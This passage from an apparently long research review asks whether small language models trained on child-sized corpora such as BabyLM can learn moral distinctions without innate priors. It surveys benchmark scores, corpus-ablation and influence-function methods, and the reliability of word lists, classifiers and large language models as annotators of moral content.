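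Results are somewhat better with ten times as much text. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) cites 80.75%, from a Strict model, as the best English BLiMP score in May. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that a transformer with an added mechanism for representing relations between words scored 59.5% on EWoK, the highest on the Strict track at the time.

Training on text from real children's lives gives similar results. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of videos recorded around individual children aged 6 to 36 months. The models' grammar improved acceptably with more data, but their knowledge of meanings and of the world improved more slowly than in models trained on synthetic text. The models also differed considerably depending on which child's transcripts they were trained on, and these differences were partly related to how interactive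 the talk was. This fits Sterelny's view that both the amount of a child's experience and the way adults arrange it matter.

Moral judgment depends heavily on knowledge these models lack, such as what people believe and what their actions will cause. *BABYREASONINGBENCH* (Dhole, 2026) tested some of this knowledge by turning 19 classic experiments from developmental psychology into multiple-choice questions, 11 for each. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and Dhole checked them. Dhole tested two plain GPT-2 models from the BabyLM organizers, one with a training budget of 10 million words and the other with 100 million. The first answered 109 of the 209 questions correctly, and the second, with ten times the text, answered 112. If each question had two options, both scores are about what guessing would give.

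The differences look larger on individual tasks. The model trained on 100 million words answered all 11 questions about physical cause and effect correctly, while the model trained on less text got 7 right. On working out causal structure, the model with more text got 2 right and the other got 9. In one false-belief task, where a person has to look for an object that someone moved in their absence, the score rose from 4 to 7 with more text. Both models scored 7 on the Sally-Anne task, which also tests false belief.

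Eleven questions are too few to interpret most of these differences. Someone answering by coin toss would score between 3 and 8 about 93% of the time. A perfect score is harder to explain by luck, but the model trained on less text also got one, on a number task where the other model got 6, so the wording of the answers may have given some of them away. At best, these models have an unreliable grasp of other people's beliefs. Such a model might fail to tell an honest mistake from malice because it misunderstood the story, so a moral test also needs questions that check comprehension.

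Some abilities also appear late in training. In the 2025 results, scores for forming the past tense of invented verbs stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words and then began to rise. A moral distinction that is absent after 10 million words might likewise appear after 60 million. Researchers could test for this because BabyLM requires entrants to save copies of their model at regular intervals.

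### What the corpus adds and what it leaves out

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) objects that researchers don't agree on what a realistic corpus for a child would be. Film subtitles and encyclopedia articles are clearly not what a toddler hears, though this mismatch may not harm grammar learning. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on speech to children with models trained on Wikipedia, in English, French and German. Speech to children brought no consistent benefit, and the Wikipedia models did better in most cases.

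The film subtitles in the BabyLM corpus are a bigger problem for studying morality than for studying grammar. Films are full of murder, betrayal and revenge, with characters arguing about who is to blame, and no four-year-old hears 20 million words of film dialogue. If a model trained on the corpus judged moral cases well, a nativist could reasonably answer that it learned from the films. If it judged them badly, the failure would be stronger evidence for built-in priors, because the model had more moral material to learn from than a child does. Training only on CHILDES and the children's stories would remove most of the problem and still leave about 54 million words.

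*LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller et al., 2026) limited the content of the training text but not the amount. It kept only material that fits the American elementary-school curriculum, which left 88 billion tokens, hundreds of times what a child hears. Larger models were better at the mathematics in that curriculum but improved little on problems that needed more advanced skills. In this case, at least, a bigger model did not make up for content missing from the text.

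Children also see things, get hurt and get told off, and transcripts capture very little of this. BabyLM has tried to supply some of this experience by letting entrants train on captioned pictures, but in 2024 and 2025 no entry in that track beat the organizers' baselines. Models described in a paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* did use images to improve on earlier baselines, but they still lagged behind text-only models on tests of language alone.

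Correction has not helped much either. In the winning entry of the 2025 interaction track, a small model wrote story continuations and learned from Llama's scores for their coherence, readability and creativity. It averaged 37.6 across all measures, compared with 43.5 for the best text-only baseline. These results are weak evidence about childhood, because neither story scores nor captioned photographs have much to do with moral experiences such as making a friend cry or being scolded for taking another child's cookie.

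It would be more impressive for a text-only model to learn to distinguish means from side effects, because it would lack evidence that every child has. If the model failed, an empiricist could still say that children learn the distinction from experience the model lacked, such as tears and scoldings.

Teacher models cause a different problem. BabyLM counts the words a teacher generates towards the learner's budget, but not the trillions of words the teacher was trained on. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained a model on text that a large language model had summarized and translated, and it led the multilingual track when submitted. This method is sensible for engineering, but in a moral experiment a summary might keep the parts of a story that show who was at fault and drop the rest, and that selection would reflect what the large model had learned about blame.

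An experiment with a teacher model shows what a child could learn from well-chosen instruction rather than what ordinary talk contains. This is so even though parents also teach, and bring decades of moral experience to what they say.

### How much moral talk a childhood contains

In *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*, Ramezani, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 384,695 utterances by children aged 1 to 6 and 626,407 by their caretakers, all from CHILDES. They began with a dictionary of about 2,000 moral words, sorted by the five moral foundations and by whether each word names a virtue or a vice. Many of these words also have non-moral uses, such as "fair" in "did you like the fair?", so they grouped the utterances by meaning, asked people to judge 1,371 of them, and used those judgments to label the rest automatically.

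Care and harm dominate children's moral talk, accounting for more than 95% of it at age one, in words like "help" and "hurt". Fairness and cheating come next and pass 10% by age six. Authority reaches 5% by age five, while loyalty and betrayal never exceed 2%. Purity consists almost entirely of religious words such as "praying" and makes up only about 0.8% by age six, though Ramezani and colleagues say it emerges before authority. They put its opposite, degradation, last. Children use the word "dirty" early, but nearly always about actual dirt. The order is broadly similar in laboratory studies, where they have established one.

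Caretakers talk about fairness more than children do, while children talk more about cheating and say "it's not fair" more often than they call anything fair. Caretakers also warn more about dirty things and use "should" and "must" much more often. Children use "mine" and "yours" most at age two, and use them in moral disputes most at age three.

These percentages are shares of moral talk, not of all talk. Suppose that one utterance in a hundred is moral. At about seven words per utterance, 100 million words is about 14 million utterances, so 140,000 would be moral. If 2% of those were about loyalty, a child would hear about 2,800 remarks about it. That is plenty for a learner using the size principle, because even three examples can make a real difference to such a learner.

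It matters more whether the remarks contain the right contrasts, which the study was not designed to test. Its categories separate care from loyalty, whereas the dispute between Mikhail and Nichols is about the distinctions between acts and omissions and between means and side effects. For example, the caretaker utterance "You wouldn't hurt Adam would you" is clearly moral but doesn't help a child judge the footbridge case.

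The dictionary count can also be too high or too low. It includes "help Carrie wash dish" as talk about care, and it misses "sweetheart one's enough", a remark about fairness with no moral word in it. When Ramezani and colleagues looked at utterances without dictionary words, care and harm still dominated children's moral talk, but fairness and authority made up more of what caretakers said.

Ramezani and colleagues also tested whether this talk could teach a simple model to classify moral statements from adult life. The model represented each word as a list of numbers based on the words it tends to occur with, averaged these over a sentence, and predicted whether the sentence was moral and which foundation it concerned. Some versions took their word representations from large collections of text and others only from CHILDES. The models generally beat chance on tweets, Reddit comments and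 statements of everyday social norms. The researchers set chance at 0.5 for whether a sentence was moral and at 0.1 or 0.2 for which foundation, depending on the number of categories.

The versions trained only on CHILDES did worse than those that also used representations from larger corpora. At classifying whether a sentence was moral, the versions with these representations did about as well as similar models trained on adults' tweets (0.65) or social norms (0.61). Speech with small children is therefore surprisingly informative for this task.

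However, the task is very different from moral judgment. Averaging the words makes "Anna hit Ben" identical to "Ben hit Anna". The models also learned from labels that adults supplied, which children don't have. The chance level of 0.1 assumes that the ten categories are equally common. If they aren't, a model that always chose the most common one could beat it. The result shows that children hear enough to recognize what a moral conversation is about, but not whether they hear enough to work out who did wrong.

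### An early test of moral judgment

Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2023), in *Mini Minds*, tested two models trained on the 10-million-word BabyLM corpus on ETHICS, a test of moral judgment that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Bebeshka, with 16 million parameters, fills in blanked-out words, and Zlata, with 66 million, predicts the next word. Bebeshka was first trained on thousands of labelled examples from ETHICS, while Zlata's prompt contained only 15 solved examples. The table gives their scores in per cent, along with those that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for guessing and for two larger models.

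| Task | Guessing | RoBERTa-large | GPT-3 | Bebeshka | Zlata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 6.3 | 56.7 | 15.2 | 64.6 | 50.7 |
| Deontology | 6.3 | 60.3 | 15.9 | 71.4 | 49.6 |
| Virtue | 8.2 | 53.0 | 18.2 | 74.1 | 72.0 |
| Utilitarianism | 50.0 | 79.5 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 50.3 |
| Commonsense | 50.0 | 90.4 | 73.3 | not tested | 53.3 |

Proskurina and colleagues report that Bebeshka beats RoBERTa-large, a model 22 times its size, on justice, deontology and virtue, but the comparison is almost certainly unsound because the two models appear to have been scored differently. On those three tasks, Hendrycks and colleagues gave credit only when a model got a whole group of related questions right. With four yes-or-no questions in a group, guessing succeeds (1/2)^4 = 6.3% of the time. Zlata's scores of 50.7% on justice and 49.6% on deontology are close to the 50% that guessing gives if each question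 counts separately.

On Virtue, both models did worse than a model that always answered "doesn't fit", even though their scores look better there. Each scenario comes with five character traits, of which one fits, so always answering "doesn't fit" would be right on 80% of single questions.

Bebeshka's scores probably also measure accuracy on single questions. If so, and if its errors were independent, it would get all four questions in a group right about 17% of the time on justice and 26% on deontology, far below RoBERTa-large.

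The utilitarianism and commonsense scores can be compared fairly because every model was scored the same way. Zlata was at or near chance on both. Bebeshka got 69.0% on utilitarianism, which is well above chance but barely above the 67.9% that Hendrycks and colleagues got from a method that ignores word order.

Neither model's result shows what 10 million words of ordinary language taught it about morality. Bebeshka had also learned from more than 13,000 labelled comparisons for the utilitarian task alone. Zlata had to learn the task from examples in its prompt, and Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM-sized budgets are too small for this ability to develop reliably. They cite evidence that the circuits it depends on form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Zlata would therefore probably have failed a test in this format on any subject.

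### The biases of small models

Proskurina and colleagues also tested which rule their models, Bebeshka and Zlata, follow when the training data fit two. In one version, a model learns to sort sentences in which a grammatical feature, such as containing an adjective, always goes together with a superficial one, such as containing the word "the". It then sorts sentences that have only one of the features. A score of 100 means that it always followed the grammatical feature, and −100 that it always followed the superficial one. Bebeshka's six scores ranged from −58 to −100 and Zlata's from −9 to −94. Three baseline models trained on the same corpus also mostly followed the superficial feature.

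Given the examples of Anna, Ben and Carl, a network with that preference could settle on the rule about the alphabet.

BabyLM's 2025 results show how much such preferences can matter. The best GPT-BERT models trained on 10 million words averaged 57.3 on the language tasks, while plain GPT-2 trained on 100 million averaged 55.4. GPT-2 would therefore need more than ten times as much data to match GPT-BERT. Part of the difference may be tuning, since the organizers trained GPT-2 as a deliberately naive baseline. But GPT-BERT's design includes no rules of English, so a large data-equivalence factor does not require a prior about the subject being learned.

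One could object that a small model's results reflect its design more than its data. With so little text, its judgments about new cases depend heavily on its inductive bias, which comes from its architecture, its training task and the method used to adjust its weights. Every network has such biases, and a child's are surely different.

The experiment is still worthwhile, because nativists claim that children need a bias about morality in particular, and nobody chose GPT-BERT's design to favour any moral rule. If a network like that learned the doctrine of double effect from 100 million words a child might plausibly hear, it would be hard to argue that a child needs an innate moral grammar to learn it. A failure would be much less informative, because another general-purpose design might succeed, just as GPT-BERT did well with an amount of data that GPT-2 struggled with.

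Training several designs on the same text would help researchers interpret a failure. If only some of them learned the distinction, the text must have contained enough evidence for it, and the others had the wrong biases. If none did, the text might have lacked that evidence, and researchers could test this by changing what it contains.

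## Removing a pattern from the training text and testing whether it is still learned

Linguists already use corpus ablation to study grammar. A network trained on ordinary text usually prefers "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" to "A sketch of lights don't appear", although the plural "lights" comes right before the verb. It may have learned that a verb agrees with the main noun of its subject, or it may have picked up the answer from thousands of sentences built the same way. To distinguish these explanations, researchers define the pattern, remove every sentence that contains it, train a new network from scratch on the rest, and test that network on the missing pattern.

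The removed sentences are direct evidence, because they contain the pattern being tested. Indirect evidence is text that lacks the pattern but still helps a model learn it. Here it includes "The sketch doesn't appear", which shows agreement, and "Anna bought a sketch of lights", which shows that "of lights" can describe a noun. A model that combines the two can get the missing construction right.

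A network trained on text with a pattern removed may do worse for reasons other than the missing pattern. The network had less text to learn from, and the removed sentences may have been unusually long or rich in rare words. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a matched control, on the original text minus an equal amount of similar text that doesn't contain the pattern. They attribute only the difference between the two networks to the pattern's removal.

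### Filtered corpus training

In 2024, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues applied this method to a wide range of grammatical patterns and named it filtered corpus training. They wrote 15 filters for English Wikipedia, most of which use software that labels the grammatical role of each word. The filters err on the side of removing too much. Each removed between about 0.01% and 18.5% of sentences. The study is also a chapter of Jumelet's doctoral thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024).

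For each filter, the researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. They tested both on BLiMP's minimal pairs and compared their scores with those of networks trained on unfiltered text. Filtering reduced accuracy only slightly. Transformers consistently predicted text better than LSTMs, but were no better at generalizing to the constructions that had been filtered out.

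How impressive this result is depends on what the filters left in. Some filters removed a construction only when it contained words from the test, so a network that never saw "those books" could still learn from "those products". Others removed a structure but kept closely related ones. One filter removed sentences like "Actresses who thought about Alice healed themselves" but kept "Mary's brother hurt himself". The networks extended rules they had seen in other sentences, which is a weaker achievement than learning a rule without any examples of it.

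Filtering can also change the text unintentionally. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) tested both kinds of network on patterns that nativists have used to argue for innate grammar, varying the corpus and the amount of data. Removing direct evidence of a pattern had a limited effect, which depended on the pattern and the network. Scores on question formation rose, probably because the direct evidence consisted of complicated sentences and removing them left simpler text that was easier to learn from. A control corpus with equally complicated sentences of other kinds removed would test this explanation.

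### Learning "a beautiful five days"

*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) reports the most detailed ablation of a single construction. It studies phrases like "a beautiful five days", which people accept even though English normally puts the number first, as in "five beautiful days", and doesn't normally allow "a" before a plural. Misra and Mahowald found 2,448 of these phrases in BabyLM's 100-million-word corpus, in about 0.02% of its utterances. They removed them all, repeated some of the other text to keep the total length the same, and trained new transformers.

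The test used 2,027 phrases that people had rated clearly acceptable. Each came with four corrupted versions, one with the adjective and number swapped and three with a word missing. A model passed an item only if it scored the correct phrase above all four. The score was the phrase's probability relative to how common its words were in the training text, so that changes in word frequency after filtering wouldn't distort the comparison.

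Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of items, and models that had seen none of the phrases passed 47%. A model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent even though the same correct phrase appears in all of them. The 47% is less impressive against a 20% baseline, but it is still far above chance.

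They also replaced the phrases with an order that English forbids, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on that corpus passed only 37% of the items testing the forbidden order. Other models had learned the real construction better than that without seeing it, so something else in English must help models learn it.

To find out what the models were learning from instead, Misra and Mahowald also removed related constructions. Phrases such as "a few days" and "six months is a long time" treat a plural quantity as a single thing. Models trained without these gave the unseen phrases a probability 36.5% lower on average. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which look like the closest relatives, made almost no difference. Control models that lost a large amount of random text did nearly as well as those that had lost only the original phrases.

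Part of the models' success came from a much more superficial pattern. In the corpus, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do, and evening this out also lowered the models' performance. This pattern can't explain all of their success, since simple models that only count sequences of two or four words failed every item.

A filter that misses some examples would undermine the experiment. In a final hand check, this one caught 17 of 18 examples. Misra and Mahowald also tested how much missed examples would matter by adding 300 phrases in a word order that English doesn't allow, which the models barely learned. This result is reassuring but not conclusive. The models might have learned more from 300 missed examples of the real phrase because, unlike the forbidden order, it has related constructions to support it.

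When the researchers left direct evidence in, they split the 2,448 phrases into halves, one with many different words and one with fewer, and trained models on each. Models trained on the more varied half generally scored better on new phrases. If moral learning works similarly, a model would learn more from ten different stories about unfair sharing than from ten retellings of the same one.

### Tracing the indirect evidence

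Misra and Mahowald had to guess which constructions might help before testing them. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead used the trained network to identify sentences that might help. It used the 15 phenomena from filtered corpus training and five 67-million-parameter transformers, each trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences.

Their tool was the influence function, which estimates how a network's behaviour would change if researchers left out one training sentence and trained it again. Doing this for real would take 2.4 million training runs. The estimate is

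f(θ₋ᵢ) − f(θ) ≈ (1/N) · qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here θ is the network's settings after training, θ₋ᵢ is the settings it would have if trained without sentence i, N is the number of sentences, and f is the error on the grammar test. The gradient gᵢ lists how much the error in predicting sentence i would change if each setting rose slightly, and q is the same gradient for the error on the grammar test. When the two gradients point the same way, small adjustments that reduce the error on the sentence also reduce the error on the test.

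H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training error curves around the final settings. The formula divides by H because, where the curve is sharp, even a small change in a setting would raise the error on the rest of the text, so removing one sentence hardly moves it. For a network with a single setting and 1,000 training sentences, if g is 2, q is 3 and H is 4, leaving out the sentence would raise the test error by (3 × 2 / 4) / 1,000 = 0.0015. A positive number means that the sentence was helping to lower the test error.

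The method needs a test score that changes smoothly, and accuracy doesn't, because an answer flips from wrong to right all at once. Dai and colleagues therefore used the margin m, the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, and defined the error on a pair as

−log(1 / (1 + e^(−m)))

This is about 0.69 when the network has no preference and 0.05 when m is 3. Pairs the network already gets right with confidence therefore have little effect on the ranking.

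The full Hessian for 67 million parameters would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries, so Dai and colleagues approximated it. They also scaled each sentence's score to stop a few sentences with very large gradients from dominating. For each phenomenon, they then ranked the whole corpus, set aside the direct evidence, and took the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the text.

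The ranking is only an estimate, so they checked it by removing the influential sentences and training again from the same starting point. As a control, they instead removed 60,000 random sentences matched one by one for length and word frequency. Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than the control did for all 15 phenomena and in all five networks. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Compared with the original network, removing a phenomenon's own evidence reduced accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, whereas removing another phenomenon's evidence reduced it by 0.3.

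Shared vocabulary explains little of this. Dai and colleagues did less damage when they removed the 60,000 sentences that BM25, a standard search formula, rated closest in wording to the test. Shared structure seems to matter more. For the 11 phenomena where they could measure it, the influential sentences met the filters' structural conditions a median of 4.7 times as often as the matched random ones. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped with a test sentence in which "themselves" refers back to "patients" across a clause about a couch.

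Some of the evidence counted as indirect is close to direct. For the test pair "this sketch" and "this sketches", one of the influential sentences contains "those products", which the filter missed only because "products" wasn't on its word list.

The largest losses were generally on phenomena the networks had barely learned. On one, they scored 31% before any removal, below the 50% expected from guessing, so a further drop means a stronger preference for the wrong sentence rather than lost knowledge. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the removal may only have shifted preferences tied to the test's sentence templates. They selected the influential sentences using one set of test pairs and measured the losses on another, but both sets came from the same templates.

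For the five phenomena with enough direct evidence, removing 60,000 direct examples did less damage than removing the influential indirect ones. This doesn't show that direct evidence is less useful, because the direct examples were a random sample, the indirect ones were the top of a ranking, and many direct examples stayed in the corpus.

That last point also limits the main result. Dai and colleagues never removed the indirect evidence and all the direct evidence together. They showed that indirect evidence supports a network's grammar when the training text also contains the construction. Testing whether indirect evidence also enables a network to learn a construction absent from its training text would require a corpus without either kind of evidence.

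Dai and colleagues trained 275 networks for this experiment, which took about 5,700 hours on high-end graphics processors even though the networks were small. The influence calculations took only about 190 hours, on slower chips.

### Where generalization fails

Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, added evidence instead of removing it. They inserted sentences containing invented words into 16 million words of Wikipedia, up to 100 times each, and trained a small network on the result. They then tested whether it had learned that a "wug" is female by having it choose between "wug has devoted herself" and "wug has devoted himself". The inserted sentence was the correct answer, a sentence with the same structure but different words ("wug is painting herself"), or one with a different structure ("wug judges her work").

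The network learned all seven phenomena from direct evidence, though some more slowly than others. It learned about half of them from sentences with the same structure but different words. It mostly failed to learn from sentences with a different structure, and in one case more examples made it perform worse.

These results conflict less than they seem to with those of filtered corpus training, because the tasks differed. Misra and Mahowald's models had to accept familiar words in an unfamiliar arrangement, whereas Oba and colleagues' network had already learned the arrangements and had to apply a fact about an unfamiliar word from one arrangement to another. The invented words were also unusually hard, because each was an arbitrary symbol with no recognizable parts. In three of the tests, Oba and colleagues also used word-like inventions with ordinary plural endings. The network scored between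 81% and 91% on these with no inserted sentences, compared with 47% to 62% for the symbols.

Dai and colleagues list three more studies (Howitt et al., 2024; Lan et al., 2026; Zhou et al., 2026) in which networks failed to generalize to some constructions. Success with one construction therefore does not reliably predict success with another.

For a moral version of the experiment, a failure to learn meaning would be more worrying. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) examined sentences like "He can't boil an egg, let alone cook a dinner", where the second activity has to be the harder one. Models trained on the BabyLM corpus were sensitive to the construction's form but scored 4.9% on a test of its meaning, while GPT-4.1 scored 94.0%. Misra and Mahowald also tested mainly form. A model could therefore learn which moral sentences sound normal without learning what makes the acts they describe wrong.

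The largest of these ablations also gives the least encouraging results. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) filtered four grammatical phenomena out of up to 5.6 billion tokens of training text. At 1.3 billion tokens or more, filtering reduced accuracy to chance or below for three of the four. They suspect that leftover word associations may partly explain the modestly above-chance scores that earlier studies attributed to generalization.

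Sindlinger and colleagues' clearest case is words like "anymore", which normally need a negative. "I'm not playing anymore" is fine and "I'm playing anymore" isn't. With 5.6 billion tokens, the model trained on the full text got 86% of these pairs right and the one trained on the filtered text got 54%, where guessing would get 50%. With 68 million tokens, the filtered model had scored only 18%. Using about 80 times as much text and a larger network mostly removed its preference for the wrong sentence, but its accuracy was still close to chance. The exact figures are uncertain because the test had only 100 pairs and the researchers trained each model once.

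The breadth of the filters probably explains much of the contrast with filtered corpus training. The earlier filters removed such words from one setting at a time, for instance after "only", and left them in after "not". Sindlinger and colleagues removed correct uses in general, which leaves a network little to generalize from. Whether a model "learns without direct evidence" depends heavily on how broadly researchers define the pattern they remove. Moral content is even harder to define this way because no fixed set of words or structures marks it.

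Sindlinger and colleagues ran these ablations mainly to check influence functions. If a model gets a pair right only when the filtered sentences are in its training text, influence functions should rank those sentences high. They measured how many of the ten top-ranked sentences for each pair contained the target pattern. With the best of three approximations, the share was up to 86% for one phenomenon, about half for two others, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". BM25, which only compares words, reached 100% for reflexives.

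Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help with "The boy hurt himself". For facts, such as which country Paris is the capital of, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both halves of the fact. Influence scores are a reasonable way to find candidates, but researchers need to remove those candidates and retrain to learn whether they mattered. They would need to be especially careful if moral verdicts behave more like facts than like grammar.

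### Changing the text partway through training

Training a large model from scratch for every question is usually too expensive. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a cheaper method in *Rewriting History*. They start from a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved partway through training, change some of the text the model read next, and repeat only that part of the training. They compare the result with a copy that repeated the same part with the original text.

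The researchers tried this on OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, repeating a stretch of training that lasted 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger. They chose facts that the model had learned by the end of the stretch, then replaced every document that mentioned both halves of one of those facts, such as "Paris" and "France", with unrelated text. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either half stopped the learning completely, but this meant changing between 17% and 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case.

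The method also works for biases. Both models identified whom a pronoun referred to more accurately when its gender matched a profession's stereotype. This difference in accuracy shrank when Nadkarni and colleagues swapped the gender of pronouns in documents mentioning those professions.

Repeating a stretch of training with the same text in the same order gave slightly different results each time, so the researchers ran each condition three or five times. They attribute the variation to the way training is spread across many processors. Anyone who runs an ablation only once risks mistaking this noise for an effect.

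The method's main weakness is that the model keeps whatever it learned before the checkpoint. Where the model still learned facts despite the removal, it may already have partly learned them from earlier documents. The smaller model had trained on roughly 2 billion tokens before the earliest stretch that Nadkarni and colleagues changed, about 15 times a child's data budget. The method can show that a certain kind of text strengthens a behaviour at a certain stage, but it can't produce a model that has never trained on that kind of text, which a test of moral priors needs.

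Researchers could save money by testing the filter before they train any model from scratch. They could use it to replace stories about blame in one stretch of training, then check whether moral judgments change while grammar and story comprehension stay the same. If comprehension fell as much as moral judgment, the filter would be removing too much other material, and they could fix it.

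## Deciding what counts as moral content and taking it out

Moral content has no simple marker like the word order that lets a filter find "a beautiful five days". It can be a single word ("cruel"), a verdict ("that was wrong"), a reason ("because you hurt her"), a law, a story in which a thief ends up in prison, or a description of everyone going quiet after one child hits another. *MFTCXplain* (2025) notes that explicitly moral language is uncommon in everyday interactions, so much of what children could learn from probably takes less obvious forms.

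People also disagree about which texts are moral. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) reports agreement scores for annotators who labelled tweets and Reddit comments by moral foundation. On whether a text had any moral content, the scores were 0.34 and 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected from coin tosses and 1 is perfect agreement. Two annotators therefore gave the same answer only about 67% and 69% of the time.

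The choice of moral theory also affects what gets removed. Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, point out that Morality-as-Cooperation, a rival to Moral Foundations Theory, includes duties to family, heroism and respect for property, which the five foundations don't cover. A filter built on those foundations might therefore leave in "Give it back, it's hers", which is among the first rules many children hear.

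### Five removals, from narrow to wide

Researchers could test several definitions of moral content by making several versions of the corpus, each with more text removed from the previous one, and training a new model on each.

| What the researchers remove | Example | Hypothesis it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Moral theory and scripture | A lecture on trolley problems, the Ten Commandments | Models learn moral distinctions from text that states general principles |
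| Explicit verdicts | "That was wrong" | Models generalize from cases that someone has judged |
| Moral vocabulary | "Cruel", "unfair", "steal" | Models learn the distinctions from the words that moral words appear with |
| Blame, praise, punishment and apology | "Dad sent him to his room" | Models infer the rules from how people react |
| Any account of harm or help | "Tom pushed Anna and she cried" | Models work out the distinctions from what hurts and helps people |

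If a model scores equally well after researchers remove some text, the text wasn't necessary for that score, but if the score drops more than a matched control's does, the text was contributing. Researchers should at least remove moral theory, because philosophers' discussions of the footbridge case would expose the model to the test in advance, and no young child hears them. They should remove law codes too, since these also state general rules.

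Removing both verdicts and reactions would test Nichols's account most directly. A learner that uses the size principle needs to know which acts broke a rule. It could still infer this from scoldings if only the verdicts were removed, but it would have almost no way to tell once scoldings and apologies were gone too. If a network still judged harm used as a means to be worse than harm caused as a side effect, both sides would be surprised, because the network would have had neither the evidence Nichols's account requires nor the innate faculty Mikhail proposes.

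Results are hardest to interpret when researchers remove the widest range of text. A model that has never read about anyone getting hurt may not know that a fall from a bridge can kill, so it could fail the footbridge case because it knows too little about people and physical danger. In general, removing more text makes a success more impressive but a failure less informative.

The third and later removals also create a practical problem, because a model that has never read the word "wrong" can't answer a question that uses it. Researchers would have to teach it a label for the judgment after training, using simple cases that don't contain the distinction they want to test.

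Removing moral vocabulary should be a separate ablation because models can respond to it independently of moral content. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined features, recurring patterns in a model's internal activity, that seemed to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones. Neutral content activated them almost as strongly as moral norms did when the sentence contained "is morally" (0.096 against 0.108). Moral content phrased with "is typically" barely activated them (0.007). Researchers who removed only the vocabulary might therefore see these features disappear and wrongly conclude that they had removed the moral content, even though stories about harm remained in the corpus.

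### Word lists and trained classifiers

The simplest filter is a list of moral words. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares three lists that moral foundations researchers use, with about 600, 2,000 and 3,200 words. The lists overlap little. Only 281 words appear in both of the shorter lists, and 89.5% of the words in the longest list appear in neither of the others.

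The lists are also inaccurate, with AUCs from 0.54 to 0.69, where guessing gives 0.5. One 140-word Reddit post counted as about authority because it contained the word "refuse". The second list assigns "father" to authority and "mother" to care, so using it to filter transcripts of family life would delete every sentence containing either word. It would still miss remarks like "sweetheart one's enough", which Ramezani and colleagues found in speech to children.

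Nguyen and colleagues' own tool, Mformer, does much better. They trained it on 87,135 labelled tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments, and its AUC was between 0.83 and 0.85. This is good enough for studying trends on social media, but an ablation needs high recall, the share of moral text that the filter catches. When they flagged the highest-scoring half of texts for a foundation, they caught 82% to 86% of the texts about it, but precision, the share of flagged texts that were about it, was only 36% to 58%.

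Precision would be far lower in ordinary text. For care, these figures imply that Mformer wrongly flagged about a third of the texts that were not about care. If only 2% of a corpus were about care and the error rates stayed the same, about 95 of every 100 flagged texts would be wrongly flagged. The error rates might well improve, since a sentence like "pass the milk" should be easier to rule out than a political tweet, but we can't assume they would.

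The annotators of the Reddit comments used the category "thin morality" for comments that raise a moral concern without a clear foundation. Nguyen and colleagues counted these as having no foundation, so Mformer learned not to flag them. It could easily miss "That was wrong" when no reason is given. A word list would catch that comment, which is a good reason to use both tools.

Classifiers also do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand Morality?*, attribute this to overfitting, where a classifier becomes too specialized in its training text. Fu and Rizoiu's newer classifier, CHARM, scored between 0.83 and 0.91 on tweets, Reddit comments and news, but 0.77 and 0.73 on two collections of everyday rules of thumb. Fu and Rizoiu suggest this is because CHARM trained mostly on concrete, opinionated text, while rules of thumb are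 more abstract. This weakness matters because rules of thumb are probably the closest of these texts to what parents tell children. Training a classifier on labelled speech to children would be better, and the 1,371 utterances that people judged for Ramezani and colleagues would be a start.

### Language models as annotators

Researchers can also ask a large language model whether each passage has moral content. Skórski and Landowska have reached opposite conclusions about how well this works. Their 2025 paper *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* found that models miss a lot. Of the Reddit comments with any moral content, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 82% and o4-mini caught 59%, while a much smaller classifier trained for the task caught 86%. The large models did much worse at identifying particular moral foundations, especially loyalty and sanctity.

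*Beyond Human Judgment*, published a month later, found that language models miss an average of 19.4% of the texts that express a given moral foundation, compared with 52.7% for human annotators. The models' false positive rate was somewhat higher, at 16.1% compared with 10.1%.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies defined the right answer. *The Moral Gap* counted a text as moral if any annotator had marked it, so a model was penalized for not marking a text even when most annotators hadn't marked it either. *Beyond Human Judgment* estimated how reliable each annotator was and gave more weight to the reliable ones. It also counted the language model as an annotator when estimating the right answers, so the model's own labels helped define them, which may have inflated its score.

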